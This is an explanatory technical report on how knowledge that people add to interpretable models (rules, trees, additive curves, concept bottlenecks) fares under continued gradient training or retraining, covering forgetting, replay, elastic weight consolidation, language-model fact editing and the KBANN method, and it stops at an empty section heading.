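# Adding human knowledge to interpretable models trained by gradient descent, and whether it survives retraining

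## What interpretable models are and what it means for added knowledge to survive

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose own parts a person can read as the reasons for its output. These parts may be if-then rules, branches of a tree, curves on a chart or named concepts. Researchers now fit many such models by gradient descent, the method also used for neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a model in small steps that reduce its error on a set of examples.

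People who can read a model can also add knowledge to it. For example, a clinician might add a rule about a drug interaction that never occurs in the hospital's records. Added knowledge is anything like this rule that a person puts into a model and that does not come from the data. As training continues, gradient descent also changes the numbers that encode this knowledge, unless something prevents it.

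### Rules, trees, curves and concepts

A rule set is a collection of conditions, each paired with an answer. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, trained one on a standard diabetes dataset and got six rules. One predicts diabetes if the glucose level is high, and another predicts no diabetes if body mass index is low. When several rules apply to the same patient, the model uses the answer from the rule that holds most strongly. A rule list instead uses the order of its rules to choose the answer. As *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) defines it, a rule list ends in a default rule whose condition always holds, so every input gets an answer.

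Rules can also add up. In FLARE, a rule classifier that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, introduced, the score of class $c$ for an input $x$ is

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_r w_{rc}\, T_r(x),$$

where $b_c$ is a starting value, $T_r(x)$ is the degree (0 to 1) to which rule $r$ holds, and $w_{rc}$ is the number of points the rule gives to the class. Their worked case is a 27-year-old in an income dataset. "Age is young" is 0.92 true of her and carries 1.13 points, which adds 1.04 to the score for the lower income bracket, while "education is postgraduate" takes away 0.73. The total comes to 2.85. Anything above zero means a predicted income of at most $50,000.

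A decision tree arranges conditions in branches. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example for credit applications, fitted to simulated data. The bank refuses any applicant who already has a loan with it. It also refuses other applicants if their balance is below 10,354.5, and above that figure it approves anyone older than 26.5. Each path from the top of the tree to a final answer is one rule.

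An additive model has no conditions at all. It sums a separate curve for each input feature:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m),$$

where $g$ only converts the prediction to a convenient scale, such as log-odds. In a model of disease risk, to take the example of Koike (2026), in *BAM*, one curve turns blood pressure into a risk score, another does the same for body mass index, and the total risk is the sum plus the constant $\beta_0$. Each curve depends on one feature and enters the sum directly, so its height is that feature's contribution, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which a person reads as a heat map. Koike's complaint is that the curves and maps people actually get from training are often too jagged for anyone to check against what is known in the field.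 That seems right, and it bears on added knowledge too: nobody can sensibly correct a curve whose shape already makes no sense to them.

Images need a further step because doctors don't reason about pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value and the model recomputes the grade. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays (a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network). It reduced accuracy slightly on a task with 200 bird species, where it got 19.9% of answers wrong, against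 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Readable models still score lower than the best alternatives on tabular data, though the gap has narrowed. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report that FLARE averages 77.67 across 42 datasets (macro-F1, which weights all classes equally; 100 is perfect). That is about level with random forests and roughly a point below the best boosted trees, but this version of FLARE averages eight models of 120 rules each. The version a person could read in one sitting, with 33 rules on average, scores 74.00.

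### Loss, gradient and a single step

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is. Marton writes it for a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ as an average over $m$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^{(j)}),\, y^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ compares the prediction for example $j$ with the true answer $y^{(j)}$. The gradient is the list of slopes of $J$, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up. A gradient descent step moves every parameter against its slope:

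$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a person adds the rule "glucose is high" to a scoring model and gives it $w = 2$ points. The only training example has a correct score of 3, and no other rule holds for it. With squared error, the loss is $(2-3)^2 = 1$ and the slope is $2(w-3) = -2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step raises $w$ to 2.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64. Further steps move $w$ closer to 3, just as they would if the starting value of 2 had not been chosen by a person.

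### Making hard conditions trainable

This works for points, but a condition such as "glucose is at least 140" is either true or false. Shifting the threshold slightly leaves the model's output exactly the same for nearly every patient, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't adjust the threshold. The usual remedy is to replace the condition with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Then $\sigma((x - 140)/T)$ gives the degree to which a glucose value $x$ counts as "at least 140". With the temperature $T$ at 10, a patient at 150 gets 0.73. Lowering the threshold to 139 raises this to 0.75, so the slope is no longer zero. With $T$ at 1 and the threshold at 140, the same patient gets more than 0.999 and the condition is nearly hard again. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which uses rules to predict the next event in a sequence, relies on the sigmoid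 becoming a true step as the temperature falls to zero, which allows training to start with soft conditions and end with hard ones.

The same trick works for trees. In the soft decision trees that Marton reviews, a sigmoid at each node gives the probability of going left, so every input travels down every path at once. The prediction is an average of all the leaves' outputs, each weighted by the product of the probabilities along its path. This makes the tree easy to train but harder to read, particularly since each node usually mixes many features. Marton's own trees keep hard splits on single features, so they are trained with an approximate gradient.

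In the diabetes classifier above, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe each numerical feature by three overlapping sets, "low", "medium" and "high", with sloping edges, so one glucose reading can be partly medium and partly high. The truth of a rule is the product of the truths of its conditions. This leaves a second hard choice, which is what feature and label to put in the rule. Each candidate has a weight and only the heaviest is used, so the others get no gradient and can never catch up. To avoid this, the others may keep a share during training. With $m$ candidates, the heaviest counts for $1/(1+\beta(m-1))$ and each of the others for $\beta/(1+\beta(m-1))$, and $\beta$ usually goes from 1 down to 0. At $\beta = 0.5$ with three candidates, the heaviest counts for one half and the others for a quarter each. At $\beta = 0$ only the heaviest counts, and the model is a plain rule set again.

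The benefit of this second smoothing is less clear than the description suggests. In their comparison of training methods, the best average accuracy, 76.90%, came from a version that kept the hard choice throughout, while the version with gradually vanishing shares reached 76.78%. Accuracy depended more on an extra term that lets the gradient reach each condition even when the product of truths is close to zero. Without this term, the hard-choice version dropped to 73.52%.

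### What people add, and why

Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, contained little except added knowledge. Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis, kept its rules separate from the code that applied them, so specialists could often write and maintain the rules themselves and follow the chain of inferences to a conclusion. Learning from data removed most of that labour, but specialists could no longer simply write down what they knew. People still want to add knowledge directly because some cases are too rare to appear in the data, some patterns in the data are accidents that a practitioner would immediately reject, and some requirements, such as legal ones, apply regardless of past decisions.

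The simplest kind of added knowledge is a rule, which consists of a condition and the answer the model should give when the condition holds. An exception is a rule for a narrow set of cases that overrides a more general rule. Compton and Jansen proposed ripple-down rules, a method for adding exceptions, in 1988 after maintaining an expert system for thyroid tests. In a common example, a rule predicts tennis when the weather is sunny and cool, and its exception predicts squash if it is also windy and humid. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert compares it with the "cornerstone case" stored with the last rule that fired, and uses features that distinguish the two as the condition of a new exception, as the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) describe. The new condition must not cover any earlier case that the parent rule got right. Exceptions can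 have their own exceptions, and the rule base in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) is five layers deep. Correcting a case this way leaves the answers on the stored correct cases unchanged, which a gradient step does not guarantee.

A constraint, such as "risk never falls as dose rises", covers many inputs without fixing the answer to any of them. A person can also define a region, such as patients under 25 with high blood pressure, and have the model treat it separately, with the answer learned from the data. Any of these additions can go into the starting weights, the training loss, locked parameters (which training cannot change), the form of the model, or an edit after training.

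### Continued training and training from scratch

"Retraining" can mean either continued training or training from scratch. Continued training runs more gradient descent from the model's current parameters, usually on new data. Training from scratch discards those parameters and starts again from newly initialized ones.

Koike's additive model uses both continued training and training from scratch. Each of its components is a smooth bump over two features. The first 150 passes through the data settle which two features each bump uses. Another 150 passes adjust only the remaining numbers, such as the bump's height, centre and widths, so this second stage is continued training with some parameters locked. Because the outcome depends heavily on the random starting point, Koike also runs the whole procedure ten times from scratch and keeps the run with the lowest training loss. If an expert adjusted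 one bump by hand between the two stages of one run, the second stage would keep the bump's features but might well change everything else about it. The other nine runs would not include her adjustment.

Knowledge that exists only as parameter values is lost when a model is trained from scratch, unless someone adds it again. A penalty in the loss or a constraint on the model's form applies in every new run that includes it. The effect of continued training is harder to predict because new learning can interfere with old. There is little evidence on fresh runs, even for rules that come from data. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, for example, say they did not measure how stable FLARE's rules are across random starts.

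### Three senses of survival

Suppose a model contains the rule "if glucose is high, predict diabetes" and someone trains the model further. Whether the rule survived depends on what "survived" means. The three senses below, and their measures, are working definitions for this report, not settled terms in the field.

Survival of the parameters means that the numbers encoding the knowledge are the same after training as before. The measure is the distance they have moved,

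$$d = \lVert \theta_R^{\text{after}} - \theta_R^{\text{before}} \rVert,$$

where $\theta_R$ contains the parameters of the rule and nothing else. Locking them gives $d = 0$ by construction. Other values are hard to interpret alone, since a threshold in milligrams and a weight between 0 and 1 have different scales. Deciding what belongs in $\theta_R$ also takes some care. In FLARE, all the rules that mention a feature share its cut points, so training can shift where "high" begins for a rule whose own weights have not moved at all.

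The behaviour survives if the whole model still answers as the added knowledge requires wherever its condition holds. To measure this, one takes the test cases that meet the condition as its author wrote it and calculates the share that still get the rule's answer. For a constraint like the one about dose, one counts pairs of inputs that differ only in dose. A region has no prescribed answer, so one can only check whether the model still treats it separately. Overall accuracy is no substitute for this measure, because completely losing an exception that covers 20 cases in 10,000 changes accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Running the same count on a model that never had the rule is also useful, because the data may have taught it the same answer.

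Added knowledge can easily survive in one of these senses but not the other. If the rule "glucose is high" is locked at two points in favour of diabetes, continued training can still produce another rule that subtracts three points from the same patients. The locked parameters survive, but the behaviour is lost because the two rules together count against diabetes. Conversely, if training moves the glucose threshold from 140 to 138, the parameter has changed, but every patient above 140 still meets the condition.

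For a rule's meaning to survive, the inputs, units or concepts it mentions must still stand for what its author meant. For concepts, the natural measure is what Koh and colleagues call concept accuracy, the accuracy of each predicted concept against its human label on held-out data. Their bird models predicted 112 attributes with about 97% accuracy. That accuracy may not hold through further training. When the concept predictor and the final predictor train jointly, minimizing the loss can shift the concepts toward whatever helps the final answer. A rule that reads "if there is a bone spur, predict severe arthritis" could then keep its parameters and fire every time its bone-spur unit is on, even though the unit now responds to something else in the image.

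High concept accuracy doesn't prove that a concept unit means what its label says. Koh and colleagues note that a model that relies on accidental correlations can score well on a skewed validation set. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A concept unit can also carry information beyond its label, a problem known as concept leakage. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a test of whether the final prediction responds when a concept's value is changed to a correct or incorrect one. Concept labels cost money, and a team that retrains on new data often has new task labels but no new concept labels. Of the ways added knowledge can be lost, that team is least likely to notice a drift in a concept's meaning.

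## When a gradient step changes a rule

Gradient descent moves a rule's parameters whenever their slopes are not zero. If the loss on one example $(x, y)$ is half the squared error, the slope for a parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\big(f(x) - y\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

An example's gradient for a parameter is the product of the model's error on that example and how strongly the parameter affects the output there. If either factor is zero, the parameter doesn't change. So an example cannot weaken added knowledge if the model's error on it is already zero, or if the output there doesn't depend on the parameters that encode the knowledge.

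In every other case, the gradient step changes the rule's parameters. This happens when the data contradict the rule, meaning that its condition holds but the recorded answer is different. The rule then drifts toward the data, however readable the model is. This is especially unhelpful when the expert added the rule because she knew the records were wrong. Less obviously, errors on inputs that have nothing to do with the rule will also change its parameters if those parameters affect the answers to those inputs.

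### Losing an answer that no data contradict

An expert wants the model $f(x) = wx$ to give 0.8 at $x = 4$, so she sets $w = 0.2$. The model is then trained on one new example at $x = 1$, where the correct answer is 0. The model gives 0.2, so the error is 0.2, and the gradient of half the squared error with respect to $w$ is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step lowers $w$ to $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The answer at $x = 4$ is now 0.4, half of what the expert wanted, although the data contained no example at $x = 4$. A second step on the same example would halve it again.

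The expert's answer fell by 0.4, while the answer at $x = 1$, the one in training, fell by only 0.1. For small steps, the change at any other input $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\big(f(x) - y\big) \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The sum is large when the same parameters matter at both inputs. Here it is $1 \times 4 = 4$, and $-0.5 \times 0.2 \times 4$ gives the drop of 0.4.

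Suppose the model has a separate value for each interval instead of the line, say 0.2 for inputs from 0 to 3 and 0.8 for inputs from 3 to 6. The same training step lowers the first value to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.8. No parameter affects the output at both inputs, so the sum is zero.

This protection also limits what the model can learn from an example. If the true relationship is a straight line through zero, the example at $x = 1$ is good evidence that 0.8 is too high at $x = 4$, but the model with intervals can't use that evidence. Sharing parameters lets a model generalize, but it also causes the model to lose an expert's answer. Intervals also don't protect an answer from other examples in the same interval. An example at $x = 5$ with the answer 0 would lower the second interval's value from 0.8 to 0.4, which would change the answer at $x = 4$ too.

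Severe losses of this kind are called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 in a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. After one round of training on adding two, the network could no longer add one correctly.

### Trees and binned curves

A decision tree with fixed, hard splits works like the model with intervals. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so a training example changes only that leaf's answer. An expert who sets a leaf's value can expect it to stay the same until new data reach that leaf.

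That changes when training can also move the splits. Suppose an expert's rule predicts diabetes for patients over 60 with glucose above 140, and the tree splits on age before glucose, so the rule shares its age boundary with patients who have low glucose. Continued training on low-glucose patients aged 60 to 65 can push that boundary up to 65 if this reduces the error on them. A 62-year-old with high glucose then takes the other branch and no longer gets the rule's prediction, even though the rule's own leaf still holds the expert's value and no training example met the rule's condition.

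With soft splits, patients on both sides of a threshold also affect each leaf's value. If the split is a sigmoid with a threshold of 140 and a temperature of 10, a patient with a glucose of 130 has a weight of 0.27 in the high-glucose leaf. His error therefore moves that leaf's value about a quarter as far as the same error from a patient well above the threshold. His weight shrinks as the temperature falls during training, so errors like his change a rule inserted at the start most during the early steps.

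A parameter can still change when its slope is zero. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, even if no example uses it. Momentum, another common setting, keeps a parameter moving for a while after its slope reaches zero.

Even when bin boundaries are fixed, added knowledge about a combination of features is less isolated in an additive model's binned curves than in a leaf. The model adds one value from the age curve to one value from the blood pressure curve. A new example from a 50-year-old with high blood pressure changes both values, and the age value also applies to every 50-year-old with normal blood pressure.

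### How much local models forget

van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman (2022), in *KASAM*, measured this effect with spline curves, which are a smooth version of bins. Each curve is a sum of overlapping bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i S_i(x)$, and only the bumps' heights $\theta_i$ are trainable. At most four bumps are above zero at any input, however many the curve has, so training at one input leaves distant parts of the curve alone.

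Their models first learned a function of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, from 10,000 points spread over the whole input square. They then trained on 10,000 points from a central square 0.1 wide, where the correct answer had changed to zero. The correct answers elsewhere stayed the same. The table gives the average absolute error over the whole input square after each round of training, averaged over 30 runs.

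| Model | Target: sum of two curves | Target: sum of curves plus a joint bump | Target: product of curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive spline model | 0.040 → 0.334 | 0.092 → 0.144 | 0.430 → 0.467 |
| Ordinary network | 0.169 → 1.279 | 0.311 → 1.465 | 0.427 → 1.004 |
| Layered spline network | 0.042 → 0.977 | 0.042 → 0.875 | 0.042 → 0.748 |
| Layered spline network with replay | 0.042 → 0.051 | 0.045 → 0.061 | 0.042 → 0.063 |

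The additive model lost much less than the ordinary network. Its losses lay in a cross-shaped region through the centre, as expected from the age and blood pressure example. The new data covered 1% of the square, but they changed parts of the two curves that apply to every input with either coordinate between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 19% of the square. The overlap of the bumps widens the cross somewhat.

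The comparison favors the additive model in places. The ordinary network had the same layout as the layered spline network, but all its weights were trainable and randomly initialized, and it had learned the first task poorly before any forgetting began. The additive model barely got worse in the last column, but it can't represent a product of curves, so it had little accuracy to lose. The intervals were fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when their boundaries can move.

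The layered spline network lost most of the protection because it feeds sums of curves into further curves, so a change in an early curve alters what the later ones receive. Such models became popular as Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, after the paper *KAN* (2024) claimed that they could avoid catastrophic forgetting. The paper based this claim on what it called "an extremely simple example".

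Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested the claim on harder problems. They first proved that forgetting is zero if no curve is active on both an old and a new task, and that otherwise its upper bound grows in proportion to the overlap. Then they trained small KANs on five addition tasks in turn, from adding one to adding five. In binary, the loss on earlier tasks rose by less than 0.000001, but learning to add one had already taught the network the other four tasks, so later training had almost no errors to correct. In decimal, the tasks did interfere, and finer intervals helped only a little. After all five tasks, the loss on the first had risen by 0.68 with 10 intervals per curve and by 0.57 with 20.

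On images, the advantage depended on the dataset. Rahman and colleagues put spline layers into an image classifier and trained it on two classes at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the spline version still classified the first two classes perfectly after learning the next two, with up to eight images per task. The ordinary version's accuracy on those first two classes fell to around 80%, even with extra protection against forgetting. On the more varied Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinary version did better. Eight images per task is a very small test, so I wouldn't put much weight on either result.

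A readable local layer can even worsen forgetting if it sits on top of a trainable network. *KAC* (2025) replaced the final linear layer of an image classifier with a single layer of splines and found severe forgetting. The proposed explanation is that one spline layer fits the data less well than a linear layer, so training makes larger changes to the shared features underneath. Rules about learned concepts may have the same problem, because their inputs also come from a trainable network.

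In all of these experiments, the old knowledge came from data, not from a person. A gradient step is computed the same way wherever a parameter's value came from, so the comparison between local and shared parameters should also hold for knowledge added by a person, though the sizes of the losses may differ.

### Replaying old examples

Replay adds old examples to the new training data. At each step the training program draws a batch that contains some of both, so the loss rises if the old answers change. An added rule may have no old examples, but a person can make them by generating inputs that meet the condition and labelling them with the rule's answer. (For a concept model, the replayed examples need concept labels too.)

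If every batch in the linear model above contains both the expert's example $(4, 0.8)$ and the new one $(1, 0)$, and the learning rate is small enough for the steps to settle, $w$ ends at about 0.188. The answer at $x = 4$ is then about 0.75, whereas training on the new example alone would eventually have taken it to zero. With replay, the loss includes both errors, but no line through zero fits both examples, so the result is a compromise that depends on the mix of old and new examples.

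The last row of the table shows pseudo-rehearsal, a form of replay that needs no stored data. Before the second round of training, van Deventer and colleagues drew 10,000 random inputs and recorded the model's answers to them. They then drew each training point with equal probability from these recorded pairs or from the new data. On the first target function, this cut the layered network's final error from 0.977 to 0.051. The additive model's error was 0.334, so replay helped more here than local parameters did.

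Two inputs are an easy case, though, because random samples cover a small square well. Van Deventer and colleagues note evidence that random sampling works less well with many inputs. Random draws will also contain very few cases that meet a narrow exception's condition, so those cases will have little effect on the loss. It is better to deliberately sample cases that meet the condition. The memory that replay needs for stored examples also grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

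### Holding important parameters in place

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that stores parameters instead of examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) starts after training on an old task A, when the program saves the parameter values $\theta^*_A$. It then estimates how much each parameter matters to task A. During training on a new task B, it adds a penalty for moving the parameters that matter:

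$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, \big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each parameter behaves as if a spring with stiffness $F_i$ tied it to its old value. Locking a parameter would correspond to infinite stiffness.

The stiffness $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the parameter, averaged over the old inputs. Near a minimum of the old loss, this equals the loss's second derivative, so it measures how steeply the old loss would rise if the parameter moved. Parameters that hardly affect the old answers get weak springs and can still change to fit the new task.

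The Bayesian justification for EWC is that the best parameters given both datasets must fit task B and also be probable given task A. EWC approximates the probability given task A by a bell curve centred on the old parameters, with a width for each parameter that depends on $F_i$. This approximation ignores interactions between parameters, a strong simplification in a deep network.

In the linear model, the Fisher value of $w$ at the expert's input is $4^2 = 16$ if the answers have unit variance, the usual assumption behind squared error. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss is lowest at $w = 0.188$, the same value that replay reached. The two methods agree because the old loss is exactly a parabola in $w$.

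EWC protects added knowledge less when the Fisher value is computed from old records that lack the expert's case. In the example, if those records all lie at $x = 1$, the Fisher value is 1 instead of 16, the minimum moves to $w = 0.1$, and the answer at $x = 4$ falls to 0.4. If a rule covers a drug interaction that appears in no record, parameters that affect only that rule would get no protection at all. Anyone who uses EWC to preserve such a rule should therefore include made-up cases that meet its condition when computing $F_i$.

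Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a fixed way, so the network had to learn the digits again. With plain gradient descent, the network soon lost the first task. An equally strong penalty on every parameter preserved the first task better but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC preserved the first and learned the second. In another test, a program learned ten Atari games in sequence. Human-level play on all ten would give the maximum total score of 10. The program learned several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below 1 because the program never could play more than one game at a time.

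Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and got weaker results. EWC again reduced forgetting, especially of the first task, but the model learned later tasks slightly less well. Over ten shuffled-pixel tasks, EWC was clearly better than plain gradient descent only in accuracy on the first task, and accuracy was lower than in the original study. Very high values of $\lambda$ sometimes made training diverge. The model also forgot much less when the tasks were more alike, with digits rotated by 0, 10 and 20 degrees in turn rather than by 0, 40 and 90.

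### Facts edited into language models

There are more tests of knowledge editing, in which people change a particular fact in a trained language model by altering some of its weights. Other people often then fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for a new task. Language models are not interpretable in the sense used here. An edit has no condition that a person can read, and most weights affect answers on many unrelated subjects, whereas a leaf in a tree may affect very few. The loss rates below therefore can't predict how quickly a rule in a tree or a curve would erode, but they do show what can happen to added knowledge when later training is about something else.

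Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked one such edit during fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". After the edit, it gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned it on ordinary web text, from which they had removed every passage containing a keyword from the prompt or the true answer. The probability of "Apple" fell to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the data and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. By then the most likely answer was "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft". As in the linear example, but on a much larger scale, the edit faded even though nothing in the new data contradicted it.

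Fine-tuning generally made the model forget more of the 50 edited facts than of 100 facts it had learned in its original training. Editing itself reduced recall of the original facts from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning barely changed it after that. The model's confidence did not predict which facts would survive, since it gave the edited answers more than 99% probability and the original facts only about 60%. Wen and Zhang suspect that the original facts lasted because the model had met them in many different phrasings and stored them across many layers, while an edit is stored in one place. If that is right, a rule that exists only as one set of hand-written numbers may be more fragile than a pattern the model learned from data, at least where parameters are shared.

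The losses vary greatly between models. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compares 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. In one set, the researchers inserted 1,000 facts with an editing method called AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned all the weights on commonsense questions. The success rate of the edits stayed at 99% in GPT-J but fell from 93% to 25% in GPT-2 XL and from 93% to 24% in Llama 2. With another editing method, the success rate in GPT-2 XL rose slightly, from 78% to 81%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J is more robust because some of its weight matrices are larger, but that is a guess based on a handful of models.

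They also used LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The edited weights therefore did not change, yet the success rate of the same 1,000 edits fell to 85% in GPT-J, 55% in GPT-2 XL and 50% in Llama 2. As in the earlier example of the locked glucose rule, much of the behaviour was lost even though the parameters stayed the same.

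Making the additional matrices local helps only sometimes. Rahman and colleagues built them from spline curves and made five rounds of edits to two sizes of Llama 2. The spline version kept more of the earlier edits than ordinary LoRA in 22 of 32 comparisons, but it had about ten times as many trainable parameters.

The evidence also conflicts on whether edits survive better when fine-tuning leaves the edited layers alone. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and found that the edits lasted as well as the original facts if they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2. After 1,000 edits, 60% survived when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, against 91% when they fine-tuned all of them. The 91% is hard to reconcile with their main results, where 49% to 57% of edits succeeded after fine-tuning, with the same model,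 editing method and dataset. If those lower figures are right, leaving the edited layers alone preserved slightly more edits in Llama 2 as well.

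## Human rules as starting weights

A person can put rules into a network before training by choosing starting weights that make the network give the rules' answers. Gradient descent can then change the rules from the first example onward. The people who developed this method intended these changes, because they assumed that an expert's rules are only roughly right and wanted the data to correct them.

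*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a procedure that builds a network from written rules and then trains it on examples. A person can read the network before training but not after, so Towell and Shavlik also developed a method for turning the trained network back into rules.

### Turning rules into weights

KBANN's rules use "and", "or" and "not". They usually build on one another, so that the conclusion of one rule serves as a condition in the next. Each conclusion becomes a unit in the network, and each condition becomes a link into that unit. A unit's output is

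$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j a_j - \theta\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ in the level below, $w_j$ is the weight of the link from it, $\theta$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

For a rule whose conditions must all hold, KBANN gives a weight of $\omega$ to each condition that must be true and $-\omega$ to each condition that must be false. If $P$ conditions must be true, the threshold is

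$$\theta = \big(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\omega.$$

For a conclusion that needs only one of several conditions, every link gets the weight $\omega$ and the threshold is $\omega/2$. Towell and Shavlik usually set $\omega$ to 4 because that worked well in practice.

Consider the rule "A if B and C and not D". Two conditions must be true, so the threshold is $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. When the rule holds, the weighted sum is 8 and the output is $\sigma(8-6) = 0.88$. If B then becomes false, the sum drops to 4 and the output to 0.12. The output is also 0.12 if B, C and D are all true, because D's link subtracts 4. These values are close enough to 1 and 0 for a single rule, but true and false become harder to tell apart when rules are chained. A unit that needs two others to be true, each at 0.88, outputs only 0.74.

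A conclusion that follows from either of two rules with several conditions each needs extra units. Suppose one rule requires conditions 1 to 3 and the other requires conditions 4 to 7. If all seven fed a single unit with equal weights, any threshold low enough for conditions 1, 2 and 3 to activate it would also let conditions 1, 4 and 5 activate it, even though they satisfy neither rule. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own unit and joins the two with an "or" unit.

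At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules and can't use any other information. KBANN then adds inputs that the rules leave out but an expert considers relevant, and extra units if the user asks for them. It assigns each unit a level, which is the length of its longest path from the inputs, and links every unit to all the units one level below. The new links start with a weight of zero. Finally, KBANN adds a tiny random number to every weight and threshold so that identical units don't stay identical during training.

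These weak links let training add conditions to a rule. A link's gradient is the unit's error times the input it carries, so a link whose weight is zero can still change. If the unit for A wrongly turns on mainly when another input E is true, E's link becomes negative, and the rule gradually turns into "A if B and C and not D and not E".

### How two examples undo a rule

Now suppose the data contradict the rule. B and C are true and D is false, so the unit outputs 0.88, but the correct answer is 0. KBANN trains with the cross-entropy loss, which for one output $a$ and correct answer $d$ is

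$$-\big[d \log a + (1-d)\log(1-a)\big].$$

With natural logarithms, the slope of this loss with respect to the weighted sum is $a - d$, here 0.88. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step lowers the weights of B and C from 4 to 3.56 and raises the threshold from 6 to 6.44, which reduces the output to 0.66. A second example of the same kind takes the weights to 3.23, the threshold to 6.77 and the output to 0.42, so the unit is now more off than on when the rule holds. D's link keeps its original weight of −4 because D was false in both examples, so its input was zero.

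The choice of loss greatly affects how quickly training changes a rule. With half the squared error, the slope is $(a-d)\,a\,(1-a)$, which is small whenever the unit is confident, even if it is wrong. The same two examples would lower the output only to 0.87 and then 0.85, and it would take eleven to push it below one half. Towell and Shavlik chose cross-entropy because a network built from rules starts out confident everywhere, and squared error would have made its mistakes very slow to correct. Someone who wants a rule to last might prefer squared error, but it would only delay the change.

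### A penalty for leaving the starting weights

Towell and Shavlik also propose a term that discourages changes to the original rules. They add to the loss

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2},$$

where $w_i^{\text{init}}$ is the starting value of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like elastic weight consolidation, it ties weights to old values, but here the old values come from a person and all of them count equally.

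The fraction keeps the penalty for moving any one weight from exceeding $\lambda$. Moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of $\lambda/2$, and moving it by 3 adds $0.9\lambda$. The pull back toward the starting value is strongest when a weight has moved by about 0.58 and then fades. The total penalty is lower for a few large changes than for many small ones. This makes the result easier to read, because most of the links stay near their starting values and the few that have moved stand out.

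However, the penalty does not guarantee that a particular rule will survive. Suppose training continues on the contrary example above, with the penalty applied to the two weights and the threshold. If $\lambda$ is 1, the output settles at about 0.63 and the rule still holds, though weakly, but if $\lambda$ is 0.5, it settles at about 0.24 and the rule is lost. The value of $\lambda$ needed to keep a rule can't be determined from the rule alone, because it depends on how many examples contradict the rule and how strongly other examples support it.

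Towell and Shavlik left this penalty out of all their 1994 experiments because its main benefit is readability, which they did not study there. They report that it helped in other work.

### Finding promoters and splice junctions

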